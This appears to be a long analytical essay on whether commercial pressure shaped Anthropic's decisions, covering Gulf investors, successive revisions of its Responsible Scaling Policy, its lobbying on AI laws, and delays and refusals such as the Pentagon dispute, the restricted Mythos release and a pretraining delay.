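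MGX is the more sensitive investor. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023 specifically to invest in AI, and it aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, founded it. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) identifies its chairman as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Anthropic's executives cited national security as the reason for refusing Saudi money in 2024, but two years later the company took money from MGX.

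The amounts are mostly secret. The best indication is from Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), whose unnamed sources said in February that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

| Date | Deal | Gulf investors | Known amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sale of FTX's shares | Mubadala | about $500 million, paid to FTX | CNBC and other press reports |
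| September 2025 | Series F, $13 billion | QIA | undisclosed | Anthropic; bne IntelliNews |
| February 2026 | Series G, $30 billion | QIA and MGX, which was a co-lead | hundreds of millions of dollars under discussion with MGX | Zawya; Bloomberg; Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | Series H, $65 billion | QIA and MGX | undisclosed | Zawya; Semafor |

If MGX put in $500 million in February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, it would have bought only about 0.13% of the company, far less than the 3% that Mubadala got for a similar sum in 2024. Amazon and Google, the two biggest corporate shareholders, are expected to hold 14.7% and 13.7% after the public share sale, each about a hundred times as much (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

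The Gulf funds' legal rights also look ordinary. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 contracts and other documents that Anthropic filed with its S-1. They include one investors' rights agreement and five separate financing agreements, all five with Amazon, Google or the chip company Broadcom. A company has to file only its important contracts, so Anthropic could have a minor side agreement with a Gulf fund that it didn't file. But the founders and a trust hold special shares that leave every outside investor with little voting power. As far as the public documents show, the Gulf funds have the purely financial stakes that Amodei described.

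MGX has said little about what it wants from the investment. In a May statement quoted by The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, MGX said it was excited to support safety research, more computing capacity and the growth of Anthropic's products. Zawya's account of what the round would pay for is almost identical, so MGX was probably repeating Anthropic's announcement.

### Whether Anthropic needed the money

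Amodei's estimate that Gulf investors had $100 billion or more was reasonable, since the QIA alone manages more than $580 billion. But the decision depended on his claim that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without their money, which is more doubtful.

The three rounds after the message raised $108 billion, more than three-quarters of everything Anthropic had raised by October 2026. Anthropic still had $131 billion at that point, by Mowshowitz's count. Outsiders don't know how much of the $108 billion came from the Gulf, but even if a quarter did, Anthropic would have had $104 billion without it.

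Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, when few people would have predicted how fast revenue would grow over the following year. Money can also be useful unspent, because suppliers are more willing to sign long computing contracts with a customer that can clearly pay, and a company with an additional eager investor can bargain harder with the rest. So he may have been right that access to Gulf capital was valuable, even though Anthropic turned out not to need the cash.

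The May 2026 round is harder to defend in this way. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half of that year, and investors were ready to put $65 billion into the round. Amodei had presented Gulf money as a regrettable way to stay in the race. If that regret had much effect on Anthropic's decisions, the company might have been expected to stop taking the money once so many others were offering theirs. Instead, it accepted money from both funds again. Perhaps it didn't want to offend existing shareholders, but that would be an example of the soft influence Amodei had told his staff to expect.

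### A compromise with its costs stated

The critics' best evidence of motivated reasoning is that Anthropic ignored Gulf governments as a source of funds while it could raise enough elsewhere, then found good reasons to approach them when it wanted far more money.

But people who are fooling themselves usually play down the drawbacks of what they want to do, and Amodei told his staff that the money would benefit dictators and might make the company more reluctant to refuse its investors later. He could have said that the Gulf states were reforming, or that shareholders without votes have no influence. He had some reason to sound troubled, because his staff had joined for the mission and might leave over this. Still, if he had only wanted to soothe them, he would hardly have told them that the investors could gain soft power over the company.

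Amodei made the opposing principle sound easier to dismiss than it was. Hardly anyone thinks a company must ensure that no bad person benefits from its success. The serious objection was that an authoritarian government would gain a stake in the company, and possibly some influence over it, when Amodei himself thinks such governments might use its technology to overpower democracies. His less quotable answer to that objection was to limit the investors to financial stakes.

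The harm he admitted to was also fairly small. The hypothetical $500 million investment from February would have grown to roughly $2 billion by the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, even after allowing for the new shares issued since. That gain supports the headline of Fitzgerald (2026), *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, but $1.5 billion adds little to the power of a government whose AI fund alone is aiming for $100 billion.

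If money distorted Amodei's judgement, it probably did so by inflating his estimate of how much Anthropic needed the investment. Kunda's experiments suggest that people deceive themselves most easily when the evidence is ambiguous. Although it was clear who would profit from Gulf investment, nobody could measure how much harder it would be to compete without it. A leader who wanted the money could therefore overestimate the need for it without noticing. Amodei was open about the drawbacks of taking the money, but he could still have been wrong about how much it would help.

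The episode nevertheless looks more like a knowing compromise than self-deception. Amodei thought Gulf investment was bad in some ways, feared Anthropic would fall behind without it, and went ahead. This is evidence that the need for capital changes what the company is willing to do, but much weaker evidence that it changes what its leaders believe.

### Signs of influence since

Nobody seems to have publicly traced any of Anthropic's later decisions to a Gulf investor. This is only mildly reassuring, because soft influence tends to prevent things from happening. If Amodei decided not to give a speech criticising the UAE, for example, outsiders would probably never know.

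The Gulf funds want Anthropic's share price to rise, as do all its other shareholders, including the mutual funds and pension funds that invested in the same rounds. If every Gulf fund sold its shares, Anthropic's managers would feel almost the same pressure to release the next model on time. MGX may even care less than most shareholders about a delay at Anthropic, because it also owns parts of OpenAI and xAI, which would pick up some of the lost customers. It would have more to lose from a slowdown across the whole industry, which Amodei called for in September 2026, when both funds were shareholders and the public share sale was two months away.

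The UAE also wants advanced computing at home and closer ties with American technology companies. In a report on the listing, Fitzgerald wrote that an Emirati delegation was seeking to deepen its engagement with US firms at the time. Gulf influence would therefore be more likely to affect where Anthropic builds data centres, or what it says about exporting chips to the region, than when it releases a Claude model.

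Anthropic's suppliers have more visible influence over it. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, though Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published agreement. If a long delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose access to money without anyone having to intervene. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that all seven buyers in the latest private placement, suppliers among them, were technology companies, so Anthropic did not turn to the Gulf funds for that money.

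Since the listing, Anthropic has also lost most of its power to choose its shareholders. Any fund, including the Saudi investors Anthropic turned away in 2024, can buy the shares on the stock exchange unless the US government objects.

### From choosing investors to delaying models

Accepting a dictator's money and releasing a model too soon would be different failures. Choosing investors is largely a question of values. Amodei knew who owned the funds, and someone with no shares in Anthropic could have weighed the same facts and agreed with him. Deciding whether to delay a model depends much more on estimating its danger, which managers have to do from ambiguous test results. A leader may compromise over investors and still interpret those results accurately. The Gulf fundraising is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic underestimates the risks of its models.

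The Gulf episode is better evidence of how Anthropic behaves when it would prefer everyone to hold back and its rivals don't. Amodei wanted a rule that would keep all developers from building in the Gulf, failed to get it, and concluded that Anthropic couldn't stand aside completely. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as taking a similar position on pacing. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but it wants the rest of the plan to apply across the industry. It has since delayed one model's training without waiting for others to do the same.

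An executive with no financial stake could reason in the same way, and would sometimes be right to. But this reasoning can justify almost anything a rival has already done. In July 2025 Amodei did set a limit. He would take the Gulf's money but did not want to follow OpenAI in building large data centres there. If Anthropic ever trains its models in the Gulf, it will have gone beyond a limit he set when the company had much less money.

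## Safety commitments that Anthropic loosened

Amodei set his limit on Gulf data centres in a private message that leaked. Anthropic has also made public promises about how it would develop and release its models, and has since weakened several of those promises. Critics cite these changes as signs that financial incentives distort its judgement.

A changed promise proves little by itself, because people should change their plans when they learn something new. The timing of Anthropic's stated reason helps show whether the company learned something or changed the promise for convenience. If Anthropic already had that reason when it made the promise, something else must explain the change, but a reason based on something it learned later may be enough.

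### The early assurance about the frontier

In late October 2022, when Anthropic had no public product, the writer Gwern Branwen discussed the company's plans with Dario Amodei. Branwen came away believing Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and wait for a rival to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, thought Amodei had made such a commitment. Mikhail Samin, a critic who has collected accounts from people close to the company, says that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

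These are recollections, and none of the three has pointed to a written promise. Some Anthropic employees later said that holding back had been a priority but never a policy. The company's early behaviour fits either version. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, then released it in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By March 2024 it was competing with OpenAI for customers, and that month it released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its peers on most common tests.

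Anthropic did not announce a change of policy, so it gave no reason for one that could be tested. The best innocent explanation is that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about a month after Branwen's conversation. Before then, a company could hope to avoid starting a race by keeping its best model private. Once the race had started, keeping a model private did much less good. That new information could justify a new policy, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic let its supporters go on believing in the old one. Three people have similar memories of what Amodei said, so he probably said something close to it, though investors can easily mistake a plan for a commitment.

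Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described a different approach in March 2024. The company would write commitments into the RSP, its published safety rules, then build and release models only within those limits. Anyone who no longer trusted the earlier assurance could therefore rely on the RSP instead.

### What the first policy promised

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic based the policy's numbered levels on those used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. An "AI Safety Level" (ASL) specifies the safeguards a model needs once it has certain abilities. For example, a model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe needs ASL-3 safeguards, which include security that makes it hard for criminals to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

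Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. A footnote added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic allowed for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe, but said it would loosen the rules only after consulting governments. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

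Anthropic said from the start that it would revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its board had the power to do so. But it treated its commitment to pause as more than provisional. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

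By July 2026 there had been nine versions, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three; a new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no promise to define each safety level in advance |
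| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Less protection required against theft by employees |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone; new risk reports and safety roadmaps |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Four further revisions |

Anthropic dropped the promise about finances without recording the change in its changelog or giving a reason. Its cash would now cover a pause of some months, but signing its computing contracts was close to the opposite of planning for a long pause.

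Anthropic did give a reason for dropping another promise, to define ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3. It said that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic could plausibly have learned this by trying to write the later levels, so the explanation passes the test. The company was less open about the timing. Samin says the promise disappeared in October 2024, five months before Anthropic acknowledged the change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 came out. It later added that a marked-up copy of the policy on Anthropic's website did discuss the change.

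### The security rule of May 2025

Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes them as a precaution, because the company hadn't determined whether the model needed them. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had loosened the ASL-3 security requirements.

The earlier rule covered theft by employees and explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, also excludes any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. The rule still covers theft by a recruiter with no such access, but it no longer covers theft by an engineer who maintains the servers Claude runs on. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has worked with Anthropic, welcomed the new protections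 but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute".

Anthropic had a model ready to sell, so a delay would have been expensive. In the changelog, it justified the change by saying that ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with weapons. It said they would be more likely to get that help through a "jailbreak", a trick that makes a model ignore its restrictions, than through a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out.

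This argument is sensible, but Anthropic already knew about jailbreaks and how few employees could steal a model when version 2.1 took effect six weeks earlier. It could have made the same argument then, so the stated reason fails the test.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, offers another explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access, which he considers an unrealistic goal "for the amount of time we ended up having". Organisations often find that a rule is unclear or too demanding when they first have to follow it, and clarifying it then can be innocent. But Anthropic chose the release date and could have delayed it. Of all the changes, this one looks most like a commercial deadline shaping a safety rule, even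 if the added danger was small.

### The promise to stop alone

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

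Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to finish an equally powerful model. One rival has excellent safeguards, the other has poor ones, and Anthropic's aren't ready. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop, but the new one allows it to carry on because it has no lead and one rival's safeguards are poor. In a close race with several companies, the two situations that require a delay are unlikely to arise often.

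Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls that explanation an oversimplification that "doesn't seem wrong". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a less hostile analysis by an AI governance research group, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't in place.

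Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic's safety policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She said the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, to show that it was "open for business". Anthropic did raise $30 billion that month, but Khlaaf's theory fits poorly with its S-1 filing in October, in which it still advertised its commitment to safety on the cover.

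### Four reasons for the change

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, and the new policy adds a fourth.

The first reason is that tests of dangerous abilities gave ambiguous results. By 2026 Claude could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but unclear results persuade hardly anybody. Anthropic couldn't have known this in 2023, so the reason passes the test of resting on something learned since then. However, it better explains why a pause would be a weak warning to others than why a pause would be unnecessary, since being unable to tell whether a model is dangerous may be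 a good reason to wait.

The political climate, Anthropic's second reason, had also changed. Karnofsky points out that hopes for strict regulation were near their peak in the autumn of 2023, when Britain was about to hold an AI safety summit and the White House was about to issue an executive order. The US government later turned towards growth and competition. But Karnofsky says this shift was no longer new by 2026 and did not prompt the revision.

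The third reason, that no company could meet the highest safety levels alone, fails the test. Those levels would probably require protection against the best-equipped government hackers, and by its own account Anthropic recognised in 2023 that this might be impossible without help. Karnofsky already believed it then, at least if powerful AI arrived soon. A commenter on his post recalls repeatedly telling employees that such security was out of reach, and being dismissed. Yet in May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite, Anthropic still described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

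The last reason is the company's main one. It argues in the new policy that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

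The argument about competition was already familiar in 2023, although competition was fiercer in 2026. In 2023 METR, a testing group that advised Anthropic on the first RSP, published a suggested escape clause. It would let a company keep building if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The company would have to admit openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's emergency exception was much narrower, and in its footnote the company rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse. Anthropic therefore abandoned the promise mainly for a reason it had considered and largely ruled out when making it.

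Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and he could easily be right. The test shows only that this argument doesn't explain why Anthropic changed its mind in 2026.

### Why the policy changed when it did

Anthropic may have loosened the promise because it had become harder to keep. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down just as much. In 2023 the promise had required little of Anthropic because its models were so much weaker, but by 2026 keeping it could have meant losing its place at the frontier.

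Karnofsky, who led the revision, says the original policy was a first attempt with design flaws. He says he never wanted careful companies to slow down alone, and that the RSP always left room to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* questions his consistency, pointing out that he once wrote a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. But if Karnofsky remembers correctly, he already opposed lone pauses before he joined Anthropic, so his shares in the company can't have changed his mind.

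Karnofsky admits that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to the mast, as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, and says the company is responsible for that impression. The commenter who doubted the security plans says employees used the same image more than a dozen times. The impression helped the company, because many people joined it for its responsible practices. If money influenced the RSP, it may have done so mainly by giving Anthropic a reason to leave the misunderstanding uncorrected for more than two years.

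Karnofsky also describes the kind of bias that critics suspect. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure by letting staff report a danger without automatically triggering a pause.

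This should make the reports more honest. The new policy requires a report every three to six months, and if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain how its safeguards compare with those of competitors. But the people who decide whether to go ahead still profit from doing so. They can now admit that a model is dangerous, which they were tempted to deny under the old policy, and make a case, which outsiders can at least examine, that stopping would make things worse.

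### The condition in the S-1

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 S-1 as setting a similar condition on pacing, under which Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but take further steps only if the whole industry does.

This confirms how far the company had moved from its 2023 promise, though it didn't withdraw anything Amodei had promised in September. The argument about less careful rivals fails the test here too. The filing also came less than a month before the public share sale, when a promise to stop alone might have deterred buyers.

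Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the S-1. The best innocent explanation is that a company has little reason to promise investors sacrifices it may never have to make. The training delay Anthropic announced in November, without waiting for other companies, supports his view. But that delay was voluntary, and it doesn't restore the rule Anthropic gave up in February, which could have forced it to wait.

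### What Anthropic asked of lawmakers

A company that thinks stopping alone is pointless should want laws that make everybody stop. In July 2023 Amodei asked the US Senate for roughly such laws, with compulsory tests during training and standards that every model would have to pass before release.

A year later California came close to passing a narrower law, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Under the original bill, the state could sue over an inadequate plan before anyone was hurt. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to be able to sue only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and it opposed a new agency to set and enforce standards. Anthropic said that safety research was too young for the government to prescribe methods, and that its own RSP had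 turned out to be ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product.

By Samin's count, legislators met five of Anthropic's requests in full, three in part and one not at all. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it, and Newsom vetoed it. Samin believes Anthropic was trying to kill the bill. He says the company also lobbied hard against a rule on checking customers' identities, which would have affected its investor Amazon much more than Anthropic itself. He grants that other AI companies behaved worse.

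Part of Anthropic's reason fails the test, because the safety research it called too young for compulsory standards in 2024 was even younger when Amodei asked the Senate for them. But the difficulties with the RSP were new, and someone can favour compulsory testing without liking every bill that requires it. The bill would also have bound Anthropic's larger rivals, so it's unclear whether blocking it served the company's commercial interests.

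In 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but wanted those laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency", which left out the audits and standards he had described in his Senate testimony. Jack Clark, a co-founder who speaks for the company on policy, warned that fines under New York's RAISE Act were "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models, so the objection was weak, whatever its motive. Anthropic now counts the RAISE Act and SB 53, a later California law, among the successes its RSP helped inspire. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither sets the kind of standard Amodei had described to the Senate.

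By November 2026 he was again asking for compulsory tests and audits, along with a speed limit on automated AI research. He had softened his position while federal politics was turning against regulation. By the time he hardened it again, he had become alarmed by the speed of AI progress, and his company was worth far more than it had been in 2024.

### Whether the changes all go one way

Samin thinks the direction of the changes is more revealing than any single one. He argues that Anthropic's leaders always have reasonable-sounding explanations, but that each change makes the company more like an ordinary competitor. If the leaders were honestly learning about many different issues, he would expect their views to shift in different directions, as in a random walk.

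However, fiercer competition and weaker prospects for regulation could lead a sincere company to loosen several promises. A list of broken promises also leaves out the times Anthropic became stricter. It added thresholds for models that accelerate AI research or help state weapons programmes, and it gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards before establishing that the model needed them.

Anthropic described its first policy as "building the airplane while flying it". Rules based on guesses will contain mistakes, so some should have turned out too lax and others too strict. Anthropic did correct both kinds when it revised its tests and thresholds. But Samin's argument is stronger for the promises that could have forced the company to delay a model or made a long pause affordable. Between 2023 and February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise about finances, narrowed its promise about theft by employees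 and made its promise about pausing depend on its rivals.

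## Delays and refusals that cost Anthropic money

In the years it loosened those promises, Anthropic also turned customers away and held back models it could have sold. Amodei writes that at many points the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

Giving up revenue is different from giving up the lead. If Anthropic refuses a contract, it loses the payment but can still train its next model on schedule. Stopping its researchers from using its best model may not reduce sales this quarter, but it may put Anthropic behind OpenAI by next quarter. The critics complain mainly that Anthropic won't let itself fall behind, so its willingness to forgo revenue addresses only part of their criticism.

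### Amodei's list

Amodei's November essay links to his October reply to Nathan Calvin, in which he listed nine choices from the past year that he considers commercially costly and good for safety. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic:

- supported SB 53, the California law
- filtered biological questions aggressively
- delayed Mythos
- published an essay called *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- clashed with the Pentagon
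- backed export controls
- refused to sell to companies based in China
- published long reports on its models
- gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

The gift of stock is by far the largest in dollars. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $88 billion at the close of its first day of trading, and the other shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller part of the company. But the gift didn't delay any model. The strict biological filters will sometimes refuse biologists with legitimate questions. Amodei says Anthropic has strong filters because it saw worrying results in trials of how much its models could help with weapons, and that it has blocked what may have been real attempts. Publishing an essay costs almost nothing, though it may annoy a government.

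Amodei concedes that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these delays and refusals. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial and sees no "nefarious schemes", but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced Anthropic to act as it did.

Amodei also chose what to put on the list. It wouldn't include delays that his staff proposed and he turned down, and outsiders don't know how often that has happened.

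### The Claude that Anthropic kept back in 2022

Anthropic could have released the first Claude before ChatGPT came out. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei as saying the company feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thinks the delay probably gave the world "a few months", and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI.

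The cost of waiting looks enormous in hindsight, and the founders and early investors bore it. Nobody knew in 2022 how large it would be. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, which had released it as a research preview. Anthropic also had ordinary business reasons to wait, since it was a small company that might not have had the chips to serve millions of users.

Amodei has an interest in telling this story now, but it matches what Gwern Branwen remembers him saying in October 2022, when the story had no use as publicity. It is a rare case of Anthropic letting someone else go first. The episode is weaker evidence about the company today, because in 2022 Anthropic had no sales to protect and its leaders had no fortunes in tradable shares.

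### A week of extra tests

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, due for release within days, might help people make biological weapons. He was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. According to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, the testers were at a security conference in California and worked on the problem from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours so the release could go ahead on time. Amodei replied that "you will not do a good job" that way and told them to take longer.

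After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful", but it cost Anthropic little money. The company's revenue was between $1 billion and $2 billion a year, or $20 million to $40 million a week, and it kept selling its older models during the delay. The larger risk was to the investment round, since a finding that the new model needed much stronger safeguards would have come at a terrible time.

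A manager hoping for good news would also have ordered more tests after an alarm, and here the extra tests did bring good news. In Amodei's favour, his staff offered him a quick answer and he refused it. A selfish motive could explain the refusal, since a week's delay would have hurt the company much less than selling a dangerous product just as investors were committing billions. The account also comes largely from Amodei, in an interview. Still, someone who let the release schedule wholly determine his judgement would have taken the 72 hours.

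### Customers in China

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies majority-owned by Chinese groups, including those that operate outside China. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) gives an annual rate of about $7 billion for Anthropic's revenue by October, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 3%.

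The ban follows from Amodei's long-standing argument that authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI. It also protects Anthropic against "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thinks Chinese developers have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If so, Anthropic gave up a little revenue and strengthened its lead. A company that cared only about long-run profit could have made the same choice.

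### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic took a much bigger risk in February 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said the department gave the company three days to accept its terms and threatened otherwise to label it a "supply-chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. The interviewer said the Pentagon claimed to have accepted both restrictions in principle. Amodei blamed the failure to reach a deal partly on the deadline.

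President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department applied the label. The company sued, largely won in a lower court and then lost on appeal by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports.

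The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue, but the label could have cost Anthropic far more. *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) explains that if the label were interpreted broadly, every company that does business with the department would have had to stop using Claude. That could have included some of Anthropic's largest customers. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144% in the following quarter, so any lost business was small compared with the new business.

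Mathews interviewed six investors and found them divided. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints". Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Alberto Emprin, who runs 3LB Seed Capital, published an essay defending it. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the business, but thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

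The biggest investors mattered more than these and were less outspoken. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up with Pete Hegseth, the head of the department. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution. If they pressed Anthropic to back down, they failed. That is some evidence that Anthropic's investors don't control it, though they were divided and the company didn't yet have a daily share price.

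A manager thinking only of the business would probably have found wording that both sides could sign. The best selfish explanation for the refusal is that it was popular. Claude became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Android stores, Anthropic had its best day ever for new users, and Amodei wrote in a memo to staff that the public saw the company "as the heroes". Employees who had joined for the mission might also have left if Anthropic had given in. But Amodei could not have counted on any of this when the deadline expired.

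This refusal is better evidence than the others that Anthropic will risk serious money for a principle, but it has little to do with slowing down. The company objected to two uses of its models and kept developing them as fast as before.

### Keeping Mythos from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking for general sale. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers could use them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, which supports Anthropic's warning. Epoch AI considered the model's practical advantage in finding flaws unclear.

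On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers had waited about two months. Nobody outside the company knows how much they would have paid for Mythos in that time. If it would have raised Anthropic's sales by a tenth, the company gave up nearly $800 million in sales. The delay also put companies outside the programme at a disadvantage, because they had to protect their software without Mythos.

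Anthropic had several commercial reasons to wait. A restricted launch attracts attention, pleases the large companies that get access and reduces the developer's risk of being blamed for an attack. A company short of chips may also prefer to sell a new model that needs a lot of computing power to a few customers first.

The restriction limited outsiders' access to the model, but Anthropic's own researchers could keep using it to build its successors. Rivals could neither buy it nor train on its answers. The delay cost Anthropic revenue, but it may well have helped the company's lead over them.

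### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several measures that come closer to what the critics are asking for, because some of them affect research as well as sales.

The best-known case is a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and code. Anthropic postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

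Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei admitting that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The six-week delay in the headline applies to training, while the pause in releases has no fixed end. The company also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

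Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment.

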